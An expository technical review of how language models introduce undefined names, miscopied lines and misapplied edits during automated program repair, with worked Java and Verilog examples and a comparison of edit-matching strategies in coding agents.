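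In the Closure Compiler, a Google tool for optimising JavaScript and one of the projects in Defects4J, a single function can run to about a hundred lines, so a model can have the right function and still edit the wrong statement. A more precise location might prevent some of these errors, but there is less reason to expect it to prevent undefined names, such as `carry_in` in the adder.

Supplying the right functions did not eliminate undefined names. We can't tell whether it reduced them, because the study has no condition without this function-level location. The experiments that do vary the location mostly measure how many repairs succeed.

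The two kinds of error may overlap more than the table suggests. The researchers classed a patch as being in the wrong location only if it compiled, as all 271 did. A patch that edited the wrong statement and also used an undefined name would have been classed under undefined names, so it is unknown how many of those 65 patches were also in the wrong place.

### A missing letter in Closure-1

Cai and colleagues illustrate undefined names with Closure-1, a bug in the part of the Closure Compiler that deletes unused variables from JavaScript programs. It also deleted unused function parameters, which changes the number of parameters that JavaScript reports for a function. The developers' fix makes the compiler leave parameters alone unless the user has allowed it to remove unused global variables. In shortened form:

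```
private final boolean removeGlobals;

private void removeUnreferencedFunctionArgs(Scope fnScope) {
  if (!removeGlobals) {
    return;
  }
  ...
}
```

The model's patch referred to `removeGlobal`, without the final "s". The project doesn't define that name, so the patch failed to compile. According to the researchers, the repair needed something outside the code in the prompt, so the model generated a sensible name without being able to check it.

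They also write that the developers' fix introduced `removeGlobals` as a new variable, which appears to be a mistake. In the repaired source file, Closure Compiler's *RemoveUnusedVars* (2008), the variable is a field of the class. The constructor sets it and two other methods use it. A comment next to the fix begins "Rather than create a new option for this", which suggests that the developers deliberately reused an existing option. The study's selection rules also suggest that the variable already existed, because they exclude any bug whose fix changes code outside a function, and declaring a new field would have been such a change.

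If so, Closure-1 is an even better example of missing context than the researchers realised. The name was already in the same file, and one more line in the prompt would have supplied the correct spelling. It is unclear how the model came so close. The tests may have contained a hint, or the model may have partly memorised the code in training, since the project is public.

But this explanation doesn't fit all the other cases. According to the researchers, many undefined names appeared when the developers' fix relied on a new helper method or variable outside the supplied functions. These helpers didn't exist in the faulty program, so showing the model more of that program wouldn't reveal them, and the model would have to write the definitions itself. The models were apparently able to do this, since at least one patch in the sample added a new function. The paper doesn't report how many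 of the 65 names already existed in some form and how many would have needed a new definition, so it's hard to estimate how much a longer prompt would help.

### Does missing context cause undefined names?

The researchers suggest that too little knowledge of the project, poor identification of the bug's cause, and poor reasoning about which path a program takes may have contributed to the errors. They inferred these causes from the types of errors they found. They could have tested the first by repeating the same repairs with the missing declarations in the prompt and counting the undefined names again, but they didn't.

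Some repairs require knowledge of the project. *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (2025) discusses Closure-14, a bug that the developers fixed by replacing the constant `UNCOND` with `ON_EX`. Both constants are defined in `Branch`, which is in a different file that has no bug. A model given only the faulty function has little basis for inferring that `ON_EX` exists, and even less for choosing it.

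Experimental evidence also suggests that context improves repair. In *BRIEF*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model write a repair plan from a function's documentation, the failing tests and the surrounding code, and then gave the plan to a repair agent. With the newer model GPT-6-Luna, the agent correctly repaired 256 of 835 Defects4J bugs. When the researchers withheld the surrounding code from the planning stage, the number fell to 91. Withholding the failing tests instead lowered it slightly further, to 82, so a model needs more than knowledge of the project. Because the study counted correct repairs rather than undefined names, it doesn't show whether the missing code led to invented names, wrong edits to existing code, or both.

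Surrounding code doesn't reliably stop a model from inventing things either. For another bug, Closure-112, the first version of the plan referred to the expression `new Class().foo(a)`, which doesn't appear in the source. When Su and colleagues had the same model check the plan against the evidence in a separate call, it found the problem, and the next version left the expression out. The error was in a plan rather than a patch, but a repair agent that relied on the plan could have based its fix on code that didn't exist.

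More context can also make repair worse, as it did in 61 of 177 comparisons in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026). In one case, adding files to the prompt led the model to edit an unrelated one. The useful addition is probably small, such as the declarations a fix is likely to need, but choosing them before the fix exists is difficult.

An alternative is to check for undefined names after the model writes its patch. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair with Solution Design* (2024) treats a name as suspicious if it appears in the patch but nowhere else in the project. The system then suggests similar names from the faulty file and prompts the model to revise the patch. This should work well for Closure-1, where the correct name is in the same file. It is less suited to fixes that need a new helper, because a correctly defined new name would also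 be flagged.

A compiler makes the same check more reliably, and a coding agent can use the error message to try again. However, a patch that removes the error may not fix the bug. *ComBench* (2026), which tests repairs of compilation errors in C++ projects, describes a case where GPT-5 replaced an undeclared name with a declared one from nearby code. The program compiled but sent a different alert from the one the developers intended. The patch was still wrong, but it would no longer count as a hallucinated edit because it contained no undefined name.

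### Is every failed repair a hallucination?

The 72.7 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds because Cai and colleagues define hallucination so broadly that it covers nearly every way a patch can be wrong. In most of their results, "incorrect" could replace "hallucinated" without changing the meaning.

They do have a reason for using the term, since they define a hallucinated patch as one that looks plausible but isn't "faithfully grounded in the available repair evidence". If the prompt contains a failing test and the model edits a statement unrelated to the failure, one can reasonably say that the patch isn't grounded in the evidence. On this view, a model can hallucinate the cause of a bug without inventing any code.

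The researchers don't measure whether a patch is grounded in the evidence separately from whether it is correct. In JacksonDatabind-3, for example, the developers changed how the program handles missing values in two places, and Claude changed only one of them. The patch is incomplete, but the half that Claude wrote matches the evidence. The baseline is a clearer problem because its prompts contained no failing test and no description of the bug, so there was hardly any evidence for a patch to be unfaithful to. The paper nevertheless cites the low baseline scores as evidence that hallucination is prevalent.

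Other researchers are just as divided over what counts as a hallucination. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also uses a broad definition, which includes any code that fails to run or doesn't do what the user asked. *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* goes further and includes code with security or maintenance problems. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) uses a narrower definition, based on fabricated or unsupported elements, but its categories include syntax mistakes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that few studies explicitly named hallucination as the cause of the bugs they reported, perhaps because the boundary is unclear.

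Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) give the clearest narrow definition in *Refusing the Impossible*. Code is hallucinated if even a perfect debugger couldn't fix it without changing what it is based on. Importing a library that doesn't exist is a hallucination because debugging can't make the library real, whereas a wrong boundary in a sorting function is an ordinary error because the algorithm is real and only a detail needs to change. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* gives a similar rule of thumb, that hallucinated code is "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed".

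Both tests still leave borderline cases, and `removeGlobal` is arguably one of them. The variable the model needed existed, and someone debugging the code could fix the name by adding one letter. But the model wasn't shown the real name, so this was probably a guess rather than a copying error.

Dasu and colleagues also note that a failed test doesn't show whether the error is an ordinary bug or a fabrication. They therefore gave models requests that can't be met, such as using a software package that doesn't exist, so that any attempt to comply must be a fabrication. Larger models did better, but their advantage was much smaller when the request involved something that sounded real. For nonexistent packages and software features, the hallucination rate was 88 percent for the smallest models and 61 percent for the largest. These rates don't carry over to bug repair, because the false name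 was in the prompt, whereas a model repairing a bug makes up the name itself.

Under the narrow definition, 65 to 80 of the 812 Java repairs count as hallucinations, or 8 to 10 percent instead of 72.7 percent. The 65 undefined names qualify, with some doubt about near misses like Closure-1. The 15 patches that misused an existing function are borderline, because Dasu and colleagues would want to know whether the model had claimed that the function did something it doesn't. The 11 patches with missing imports or dependencies are mostly ordinary errors, since what they refer to exists. The true number could be somewhat higher, because the narrow definition also covers false claims in comments and explanations, which the Java study didn't count.

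## Copying errors and invented signal names in Verilog

The Java study had no category for missing source text, and the C++ experiments recorded it but gave no example. A Verilog repair system provides more detail because its first step is to copy the program, and its developers compared the copies with the originals. *ARSP* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which uses one language model trained to split a faulty module into fragments and another trained to repair each fragment. Software then joins the repaired fragments into a complete module.

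A fragment is a run of consecutive lines that does one small job, such as resetting the registers or choosing a controller's next state. The splitting model writes out every fragment in full instead of giving line numbers, so the fragments together should reproduce the module. The prompt requires a byte-for-byte match and includes a warning in capital letters against omitting lines.

The copies don't always match. Yao and colleagues examined a random sample of 80 outputs that failed to add up to the original code. In 72 of them, the joined fragments had the right number of lines and the right structure, but the text of some lines had changed. Their printed example contains two such changes, which in outline are:

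```
original   always @(posedge clk)
copy       always @(posedge clk or negedge rst_n)

original   if (start)
copy       if (!start)
```

The first changed line lists the events that make a block of code run. In the original, a reset takes effect at the next clock tick, but in the copy it takes effect immediately. The second change reverses the condition for leaving the controller's "done" state. Both changed lines are valid Verilog, and someone who read only the copy would have no reason to suspect them.

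A search/replace edit that quoted either line would have failed. ARSP joins fragments instead of searching for them, so an altered line would go straight into the repaired module. It could also mislead the repair model by hiding the original bug or adding a new one.

The line counts didn't match in the other eight outputs. The researchers describe lines missing at arbitrary places, lines in the wrong order, and stretches of code replaced with "...".

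Their correction discards the model's text and keeps only the positions. If the third fragment fills lines 41 to 78 of the copy, the software takes lines 41 to 78 of the original. This works whenever the copy has the right number of lines, so it fixed 72 of the 80 outputs, or 90 percent. On the modules used to test the whole system, 96.5 percent of the splits were exact and 99.2 percent were usable after correction. The correction therefore fixed about 78 percent of the mismatches there, somewhat fewer than in the sample. When it fails, a third model repairs the whole module in a single pass.

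ARSP runs this check only on the splitting step. The repair model also writes out every fragment in full, including the bug-free ones it should return unchanged. The only check on this second round of copying is whether the finished module passes its testbench.

### Why a model miscopies code that is in its prompt

Yao and colleagues suggest that the altered lines come from hallucination, but that doesn't explain why models alter them. Research on copying offers some explanations, although none of it tested Verilog.

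In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain a Python snippet briefly and then reproduce it exactly. Qwen3-4B succeeded in 54 percent of cases, Qwen3-8B in 80 percent and Ministral-8B in 96 percent. Some of the failures were copies that ran past the end of the snippet, so the failure rates overstate how often the models altered a line. The models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling did not cause the failures.

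The researchers then looked at how strongly Qwen3-8B favoured the correct token at each step. If $x$ is the next token of the source and $o[v]$ is the model's score for token $v$, the margin is

$$\Delta = o[x] - \max_{v \neq x} o[v].$$

At temperature 0, the model copies a token correctly only when $\Delta$, the correct token's margin over its strongest competitor, is positive. Most tokens had a large positive margin. When the model wrote a wrong token, the correct one had usually scored just below it. In one case the model was copying a random key and wrote `Ipv` for `IPv`, but copied everything around it correctly. Fine-tuning on the task raised the three models' scores on code to between 97 and 99.6 percent, so training can remove much of the weakness.

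Repetition is one thing that might narrow the margin. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, conjecture that models copy partly by position and partly by matching: the model finds an earlier place where the same few tokens occur and outputs whatever came next there. Matching goes wrong when the same tokens occur in several places. Here is part of a module that Yao and colleagues print, slightly shortened and with its bug corrected:

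```
if (!rst_n) begin
  data  <= 'd0;
  cnt   <= 'd0;
  valid <= 'd0;
end
else if (cnt == 'd3) begin
  data  <= d;
  cnt   <= 'd0;
  valid <= 1;
end
```

Suppose the model has just copied the second `cnt <= 'd0;`. If it matches on that line alone, there are two possible next lines, `valid <= 'd0;` and `valid <= 1;`. Matching on two lines would distinguish them. The wrong choice would set `valid` to 0 after loading. The printed module already has this bug, but there it is a fault to repair rather than a copying error.

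Wen and colleagues have good evidence that repetition matters for artificial strings. They repeated a short block of two symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The three frontier models they tested copied the string less accurately when more exact repeats survived. They also trained a small model and found signs of both position-based and matching-based copying in its attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. Larger models may work the same way, but this is still a conjecture. Meaningful text is probably easier to copy. In *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly but made errors on shuffled placeholder text. Verilog is meaningful but also very repetitive.

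A model might also reproduce familiar code instead of the code in the prompt. The altered reset line in the ARSP example is one of the most common lines in Verilog, and a "done" state that waits for `start` to go low is a standard design. A model trained on thousands of similar examples could assign them a high probability even when the code in the prompt differs slightly.

Some evidence for this kind of interference comes from tasks other than copying. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), models more often used a memorised fact over one stated in the prompt when the subject was common in their training data. In *When Names Disappear* (2025), models asked to predict the output of known programs on new inputs occasionally gave the old output. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that models sometimes return to a familiar solution when a changed task needs a different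 one.

The familiarity explanation is still only a hypothesis for ARSP's altered lines. The splitting model also receives a description of what the circuit should do, so it could have written the line that the description implies. In that case, a copying error might correct a bug by accident. One could test the hypothesis by giving the model matched modules with the two kinds of reset and counting how often it changes each kind to the other. If familiarity is the cause, the model should change the rarer kind to the more common one more often than the reverse.

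### What length does to copying

Even a tiny error rate adds up over a long file. If a model copies each line correctly with probability $q$, and errors are independent, it copies $N$ lines perfectly with probability $q^N$. With $q = 0.999$, the chance of a perfect copy is 90 percent for 100 lines and 74 percent for 300. ARSP's splitting model copies its test modules exactly 96.5 percent of the time. The modules average 219 lines, so this corresponds to about one altered line in 6,000, compared with one in 1,000 in the example.

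Other models do far worse on harder material. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had 11 open-weight models copy lists of long decimal numbers into Python code. With 100 numbers, about 41 percent of the attempts were perfect. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of 4,400 attempts was perfect. This fall is steeper than a constant $q$ would produce, but miscopying may not account for all of it. The best attempts at 500 numbers stopped at around 270, which the researchers suspect was due to a limit on output length. Random digits are also harder to copy than code, because the neighbouring digits don't help the model recover from a mistake.

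Length affects different kinds of copying errors differently. In *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, Kutomanov (2026) had seven models copy texts of random words while replacing certain words according to rules. He distinguished losing one's place in the text from changing a word that should have stayed the same. As the text grew longer, these unwanted changes became more frequent in Nemotron 3 Ultra but rarer in the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. In 72 of the 80 faulty copies in ARSP's sample, the model kept its place but changed some lines, which is why aligning the copies with the original worked so well. Alignment would work less well if longer files mainly made a model skip code. Kutomanov cites an experiment in which GPT-4o did skip more code as length increased. When translating C programs into Rust, it left out substantial parts of 1.7 percent of excerpts shorter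 than 200 lines, but of 47.4 percent at about 700 lines.

### Long modules and small bugs

ARSP splits modules to address a different length problem, which Yao and colleagues call bug signal dilution. An industrial module typically has hundreds of lines, while the bug may involve only one. As the module grows, the relevant tokens become a smaller share of the prompt, and the researchers argue that the model's attention spreads over unrelated code.

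They looked at 124 past bug fixes from a company's hardware designs. Of these, 115 (92.7 percent) changed at most three lines, and 104 changed just one. They also had two engineers divide 42 faulty modules into fragments without knowing where the bugs were. All but three of the 145 bugs fell entirely within one fragment, and a fragment made up about 15 percent of its module on average. These results are good reasons to expect small fixes, but they don't establish that a model can find a fix from only a few lines. To see that `valid` should be 1, the model has to know what other parts of the circuit do with `valid`.

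To test the system, the researchers took 33 correct designs of more than 100 lines and made four faulty versions of each, with one to four bugs. The five kinds of bug included wrong operators, wrong numbers and wrong variable names. A repair counted as correct if the module passed its testbench. The table gives pass@1 in percent. The two right-hand columns show results for the same base model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, trained either to repair whole modules or to work with fragments.

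| Lines in the module | Claude 3.7, whole module | Claude 3.7, fragments | Trained on whole modules | ARSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–199 | 46.8 | 37.1 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| 200–299 | 40.9 | 26.0 | 66.9 | 75.5 |
| 300 or more | 9.7 | 29.4 | 23.1 | 65.0 |
| All | 40.2 | 32.2 | 66.3 | 77.9 |

Every system did worse on the longest modules than on the shortest, and the two that worked on whole modules did much worse. ARSP's lead over Claude is weak evidence about the effect of using fragments, because Yao and colleagues trained their models on the same five kinds of inserted bug used in the test, and because Claude 3.7 is long out of date.

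The comparison between the last two columns is fairer. Before any training on repair, the base model scored 4.1 percent. Training it on whole modules from existing collections raised this to 60.6 percent, and adding newly generated modules raised it to 66.3. Splitting the same training modules into fragments raised it to 77.9. With up to five attempts allowed, splitting raised the score from 73.6 to 83.9 percent. For modules over 300 lines, splitting raised pass@1 by 42 percentage points, while the extra modules raised it by three. But this group seems to contain only 16 faulty programs made from four designs, since Strider, a rule-based tool that always gives the same answer, scored exactly 6.25 percent on it, or one in 16.

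It is also doubtful that dilution explains the gain, because the repair model's prompt includes the complete module as well as the fragment, which makes it longer than before. Splitting directs the model to particular lines and shortens the output to about 41 lines at a time. A model that rewrites 300 lines may find the bug and still fail the testbench because it altered some other line. The researchers didn't count how often this happened, so part of the gain could come from better copying. Part could also come from training, since a module split into six fragments provides six training examples instead of one.

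Claude's results are puzzling for the same reason. Fragments tripled its score on the longest modules but lowered it on all the others. Yao and colleagues attribute the overall drop to Claude's lack of experience repairing fragments. Alternatively, Claude may have reported more false bugs because it had to judge each module about six times, each time after reading that the fragment "may contain bugs". Neither explanation has been tested.

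### Undeclared names that become wires

Unlike the models in the Java study, ARSP's repair model has every declaration in its prompt. It can still produce undefined names, because it repairs each fragment independently of its changes to the others. If it renames a signal in the fragment that declares it, the other fragments may still use the old name. The ARSP study doesn't report how often this happened, and a Verilog compiler might not flag the undefined name.

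Java's compiler rejected the misspelt `removeGlobal`. Verilog's treatment of an undeclared name depends on where the name appears. Under the language standard from the engineering association IEEE (2006), an undeclared name becomes a one-bit wire both on the left of an `assign` and in the port connections of an instance. An instance is a copy of one module used as a component inside another, and its port connections link its inputs and outputs to signals outside it.

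The module below uses a corrected version of the adder from earlier to average two numbers:

```
module average (
  input  [7:0] x,
  input  [7:0] y,
  output [7:0] mean
);
  wire [8:0] sum;
  adder u1 (.a(x), .b(y), .total(sum), .equal());
  assign mean = sum / 2;
endmodule
```

With inputs 5 and 3, `sum` is 8 and `mean` is 4. Now suppose that a model rewrites the instance and invents a name for the result:

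```
  adder u1 (.a(x), .b(y), .total(sum_out), .equal());
```

Nothing declares `sum_out`, but the module still compiles because Verilog implicitly creates a one-bit wire with that name. The wire receives only the lowest bit of the total. Nothing drives `sum` any more, so it takes the value `z`, meaning disconnected. Dividing `z` by 2 gives `x`, Verilog's symbol for an unknown value, so `mean` is unknown for every input. A testbench that checks `if (mean != 4)` would still report no error, because the comparison gives an unknown result and Verilog treats an unknown condition as false. The stricter operator `!==` would catch the error.

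The result can look more normal if the model uses the invented name consistently:

```
  adder u1 (.a(x), .b(y), .total(sum_out), .equal());
  assign mean = sum_out / 2;
```

On its own, the second line would be an error, because an undeclared name on the right of an `assign` doesn't become a wire. Here the instance has already created `sum_out` as a one-bit wire, so the line is legal. A one-bit number divided by 2 is always 0, so the circuit outputs an average of 0 whatever the inputs. Many tools would warn that a nine-bit output is connected to a one-bit wire. An invented name for a one-bit signal, such as an enable or a reset, wouldn't trigger that warning because the widths would match.

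Tools don't all follow the standard exactly. The developers' notes in *VL IMPLICIT WIRES MINUTIA* compare two commercial simulators, Verilog-XL and NCVerilog. Both create wires for undeclared names in port connections, and both reject such names on the right of an `assign` and anywhere in an `always` block. On the left of an `assign`, NCVerilog creates a wire and Verilog-XL doesn't. The same patch can therefore compile in one experiment and fail in another that uses a different simulator.

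The standard provides a safeguard, which goes above the module:

```
`default_nettype none
```

With this line in place, both versions of the edit fail to compile. The error message in Altera's *ID:10162 Verilog HDL Object Declaration error* names the undeclared signal, which would give a repair model something to correct. However, a port declared without a type also relies on the default, so strictly it needs an explicit type, as in `input wire [7:0] x`. The setting also applies to every file compiled afterwards until another directive changes it, and can break older code that uses implicit wires on purpose. A milder option is a warning from a code checker. The one described in Sigasi's *Verilog implicit net* flags every implicit wire, because they often come from typing errors.

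Researchers could also get a fuller count of undefined names by compiling each patch with `default_nettype none`, if they first run the same check on the original module and exclude any implicit wires it already had.

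## How editing tools detect or misapply an edit that does not match the program

When a model miscopies a line into a search/replace edit, strict editing tools reject the edit, and the model can try again. More tolerant tools look for code similar to the miscopied line, so they may apply the edit in the right place or the wrong one.

### One misquotation under four matching rules

The nine-line adder has its bug in line 7, which should add instead of subtracting:

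```
7    assign total = a - b;
8    assign equal = (a == b);
```

Suppose a model misquotes line 7 as `assign total = a - c;` but gives the right replacement, `assign total = a + b;`. Exact matching rejects the edit. Whitespace-tolerant matching, which the C++ experiment used, also rejects the edit, because it would allow an extra space in the quotation but not the wrong letter `c`.

Fuzzy matching picks the code most similar to the quotation and accepts it if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A common measure is

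$$s = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of characters that the two texts share in the same order and $T$ is their combined length. The misquotation shares 20 characters with line 7, and each text has 21, so $s$ is 40/42, or 0.95. Its similarity to line 8 is only 0.71. With a threshold of 0.8, the software replaces line 7 and fixes the bug, even though the model misquoted it.

The same rule can also do damage. Suppose the model assumes that the module has a third output, which it doesn't, and tries to correct it:

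```
find:  assign less = (a <= b);
put:   assign less = (a < b);
```

The software overwrites the comparison in line 8 because it is the most similar line, with a score of 0.81. Nothing drives `equal` any more. The undeclared `less` becomes an implicit wire, so the module still compiles, and only a test of `equal` would reveal the error.

| Text the model quotes | Exact | Whitespace-tolerant | Fuzzy, threshold 0.8 |
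|---|---|---|---|
| Line 7 with an extra space | Rejected | Fixes line 7 | Fixes line 7 |
| `assign total = a - c;` | Rejected | Rejected | Fixes line 7 |
| `assign less = (a <= b);` | Rejected | Rejected | Overwrites line 8 |

An edit by line range does not quote the code it replaces, so the model's mistake about `c` would do no harm. But if a colleague has put both inputs on one line since the model read the file, line 7 now contains the comparison. The edit overwrites the comparison and leaves `total` with two assignments, one that subtracts and one that adds. Verilog allows this and gives an unknown value to any bit on which the two disagree, so the compiler does not report an error either.

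Working agents differ in how much mismatch they tolerate. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents. Google's Gemini CLI tries increasingly loose matches and, if they all fail, has a model repair the edit. Hermes, from Nous Research, tries nine strategies in sequence. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes another nine-step sequence, with similarity thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5. Tools calculate similarity in different ways, so these thresholds aren't directly comparable with the 0.8 above. Looser matching generally means fewer misquotations show up as errors, even if the model makes just as many.

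### How often edits land in the wrong place

Althoubi measured the effect of these rules in a study published in September 2026, using 640 edits to 224 real Python files. For each edit, Althoubi first defined the correct final file, then expressed the edit in several formats and simulated changes that might happen between reading a file and editing it, such as new indentation or lines added or removed above the target. Because the correct result was known, each of the 23,040 trials could be classed as a success, a clean failure or a silent misapplication.

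The table gives percentages. Where the last two columns don't add up to 100, the remaining edits failed cleanly.

| Format | Success, file unchanged | Success, file changed | Silent misapplication, file changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search/replace, exact | 100 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Search/replace, whitespace-tolerant | 100 | 57.1 | 0 |
| Search/replace, fuzzy | 100 | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| Unified diff | 100 | 37.5–53.6 | 0 |
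| Line range | 100 | 0 | 99.1 |

Exact matching never changed the wrong code, but it rejected most edits to files that had changed. Fuzzy matching applied nearly all of these edits correctly but made a few silent errors. It went wrong much more often on edits that changed two places at once, failing in 39.3 percent of trials. Each part of such an edit quotes less code, so the wrong place is more likely to be similar enough to match.

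When an edit quotes the code to be replaced, the software can confirm that it has found the target, but it can't check a line range this way because any line number up to the length of the file is valid. Edits that name a function to replace have a milder version of this problem. They changed a different function with the same name in 12.7 percent of cases, even in unchanged files.

Exact and whitespace-tolerant matching produced no silent misapplications partly because Althoubi's software rejected any edit whose quotation occurred more than once. When the software used the first match instead, silent misapplications rose to 2.0 percent with exact matching and 2.3 percent with whitespace-tolerant matching. *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), which tests edits to Dart programs, uses the first match because otherwise every short, generic quotation would fail. It acknowledges that this can silently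 change the wrong copy of a repeated line.

The rate of misapplied edits can be higher than two percent. Liu (2026), in *Copy-as-Decode*, converted 97 known-correct edits into search/replace form and applied each at the first place its search text matched. Eleven gave the wrong result, including five of the 66 edits to code, and every failure involved text that occurred more than once. A program had generated the search text from the originals, so it contained no copying errors.

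Althoubi proposes a compromise called Robust-Apply. It rejects very short quotations and accepts an exact or whitespace-tolerant match only if it is unique. Otherwise it accepts a fuzzy match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds the runner-up's by at least 0.20. In the adder, the quotation with `a - c` would meet both conditions if it weren't rejected as too short, because its best match scores 0.95 and the runner-up 0.71. The quotation with `less` would meet neither, because it scores 0.81 against line 8 and 0.73 against line 7. Robust-Apply misapplied one edit in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51 percent of the single-place edits to changed files, compared with 98 percent for ordinary fuzzy matching. This seems worthwhile when no reliable tests follow, since a rejected edit requires one more attempt and a misplaced one may go unnoticed.

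These rates probably understate the risk of fuzzy matching when a model invents the code it quotes. Althoubi's quotations were out of date, but the code they referred to was still in the file, so a correct match existed. For an invented statement such as `assign less = (a <= b);`, any match is a misapplication. The study tested only nine edits written by a real model, all of them valid, so it can't be used to estimate how often models quote code that isn't in the file.

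### Text-not-found errors in working agents

In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for failed edits in 4,000 runs of coding agents. They ran two agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, with four models on 500 reported bugs and feature requests from Python projects. They inspected a sample by hand to identify recurring problems, then searched all the runs for them automatically. Their categories of failed edits include search text that isn't in the file, search text that occurs in several places, and replacements identical to the original.

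Text-not-found errors were particularly common in runs that failed to resolve the issue, and weaker models had more editing failures than stronger ones such as Claude Sonnet 4. The errors may not have caused those runs to fail, because a difficult bug leads to more attempted edits and so more chances to misquote the code. In the most extreme case, SWE-agent with the small model Devstral made 183 failed replacements in one file before reaching its cost limit.

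The researchers say that text-not-found errors typically come from formatting or minor differences in the text. The category is therefore a count of quotations that don't match, and many of them may have nothing to do with invented code. Separating the causes would require comparing each failed quotation with the file:

- If it matches once spacing is ignored, the model made a whitespace slip.
- If it matches a version of the file that the agent read earlier, the copy is stale. It is technically missing source text, but the model didn't invent it.
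- If it matches several places, the quotation is correct but ambiguous.
- If it matches no version of the file, the model either miscopied a real line or made up a statement. The similarity to the nearest line would help to tell which.

Developers already design tools to handle cases where the model's copy of a file is out of date. *AT-AT* (2026) uses records of agents' work to rewrite the instructions for their tools. The original instructions for one edit tool said that it fails if the search text is missing. The rewritten instructions add that the model should re-read the file and copy the exact bytes, including whitespace and line endings. Bui's agent uses code to check for out-of-date reads. Re-reading also helps when the model has miscopied a line, but if it has made up a statement, it will find nothing in the file to copy.

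Many edits fail for reasons unrelated to the quoted text. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) examines 136 runs of Pi, a minimal coding agent. The editor returned an error in 128 of them, and in 125 the message indicated that the model had sent its request in the wrong format. The agent often seems to have changed the file with a shell command instead, which removes the protection of a strict editor. For example, the text-replacement command `sed` normally reports success even if it finds nothing to replace, so a misquotation would leave the file unchanged without producing an error.

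*CODESTRUCT* (Kim, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 0.85 failed edits per task with SWE-agent's text-based editor, GPT-5-mini 1.13, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B more than 14. The paper attributes these errors to text that was missing or occurred more than once. But it also reports that neither the "no text found" nor the "duplicated text" pattern appeared in the logs, and concludes that these errors are rare. These statements are hard to reconcile, though the editor may word its messages differently from the patterns the researchers searched for. Their broader search, for a replacement command followed by "error" or "fail", could also count a successful edit whose new code contains one of those words. The figures are therefore a rough measure of editing trouble and can't be read as a rate of missing source text.

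A model can try again after a failed edit, and the software around it affects how soon it does. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026), from November, compares Nvidia's Nemotron running in DeepSeek's software and in SWE-agent, on tasks where both runs had a failed edit. Within the next three actions, the model tried another edit in 23 tasks with DeepSeek's software and in 51 with SWE-agent. By the end of the recordings, it had tried another edit in 53 and 59 tasks, respectively. These counts don't measure how often the model recovered, because the later edits could also have failed or concerned different code.

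None of these studies measures how often the strongest models of late 2026 quote source text that is not in the program. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the November comparison is limited to compact models by design. Given the trend in the 4,000 runs, better models probably misquote less often, but how much less is unknown.

### Checking the quotation in FVDebug

A repair system can reject an edit that misquotes the program instead of trying to recover from it. *FVDebug* (Bai, Bany Hamad and colleagues, 2025) describes a hardware debugging system from Nvidia that does this. For each fix, the model puts the faulty code in one field and its replacement in another. The prompt requires the faulty code to be an exact substring of the design and as short as possible. Software then searches the design for that code, first exactly and then ignoring differences in spacing, and discards the fix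 if it finds no match. The system asks for several alternative fixes under several prompts, so it can discard some and still have others to try.

The check rules out quotations that don't appear in the source. However, a quotation that passes may appear more than once, and asking for a short one makes this more likely. The model also gives a file and an approximate line number, which could help to choose between the matches.

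The new code can still contain undefined names. The prompt instructs the model to write valid Verilog without placeholders such as "TODO", but the matching step checks only the old code, so a fix that added the undeclared `carry_in` to the adder would pass. The check also does not prevent the model from reporting false bugs, because the code quoted in those reports is in the program.

Bai and colleagues catch some of these errors later by applying each fix and running the verification tool again. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the first fix resolved 71.1 percent of 38 failures, and at least one of the first five resolved 86.8 percent. The substring check's contribution to these results is unknown, because the researchers tested versions of the system without several other components but never one without the check.

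### Naming the code to change in CODESTRUCT

With CODESTRUCT, from Amazon, the model identifies the code to change by name instead of quoting it. The software parses a file into a syntax tree, which represents the program as nested elements such as classes and functions. The model outputs the name of an element, such as the method `load` in the class `User`, and an instruction to replace it, remove it or insert code after it. If no such element exists, the software returns "Selector not found". It also rejects any edit that would leave the file with a syntax error.

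This rules out misquoted statements, because the model doesn't quote any, and it makes an edit that names an invented function fail cleanly. Including the class name should also prevent many of the mix-ups Althoubi found between functions with the same name.

But the model may have to write out more code. In one of the paper's examples, the model changes a method by rewriting all of it. It can then miscopy lines that should have stayed the same, as in a whole-file rewrite, though there are fewer lines to copy. The syntax check won't detect a changed condition or an undefined name. For example, `a + b + carry_in` is valid syntax whether or not `carry_in` exists.

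The approach would also be less useful in Verilog, because the two assignments in the adder have no names. Unless the software identified them by the signals they drive, the smallest element the model could name would be the whole module.

Kim and colleagues compared this interface with SWE-agent's text-based one on the same 500 tasks:

| Model | Failed edits per task, text | Failed edits per task, named elements | Tasks solved, text (%) | Tasks solved, named elements (%) |
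|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.13 | 0.25 | 60.4 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.91 | 1.09 | 19.6 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 0.91 | 0.22 | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.01 | 10.23 | 14.8 | 16.0 |
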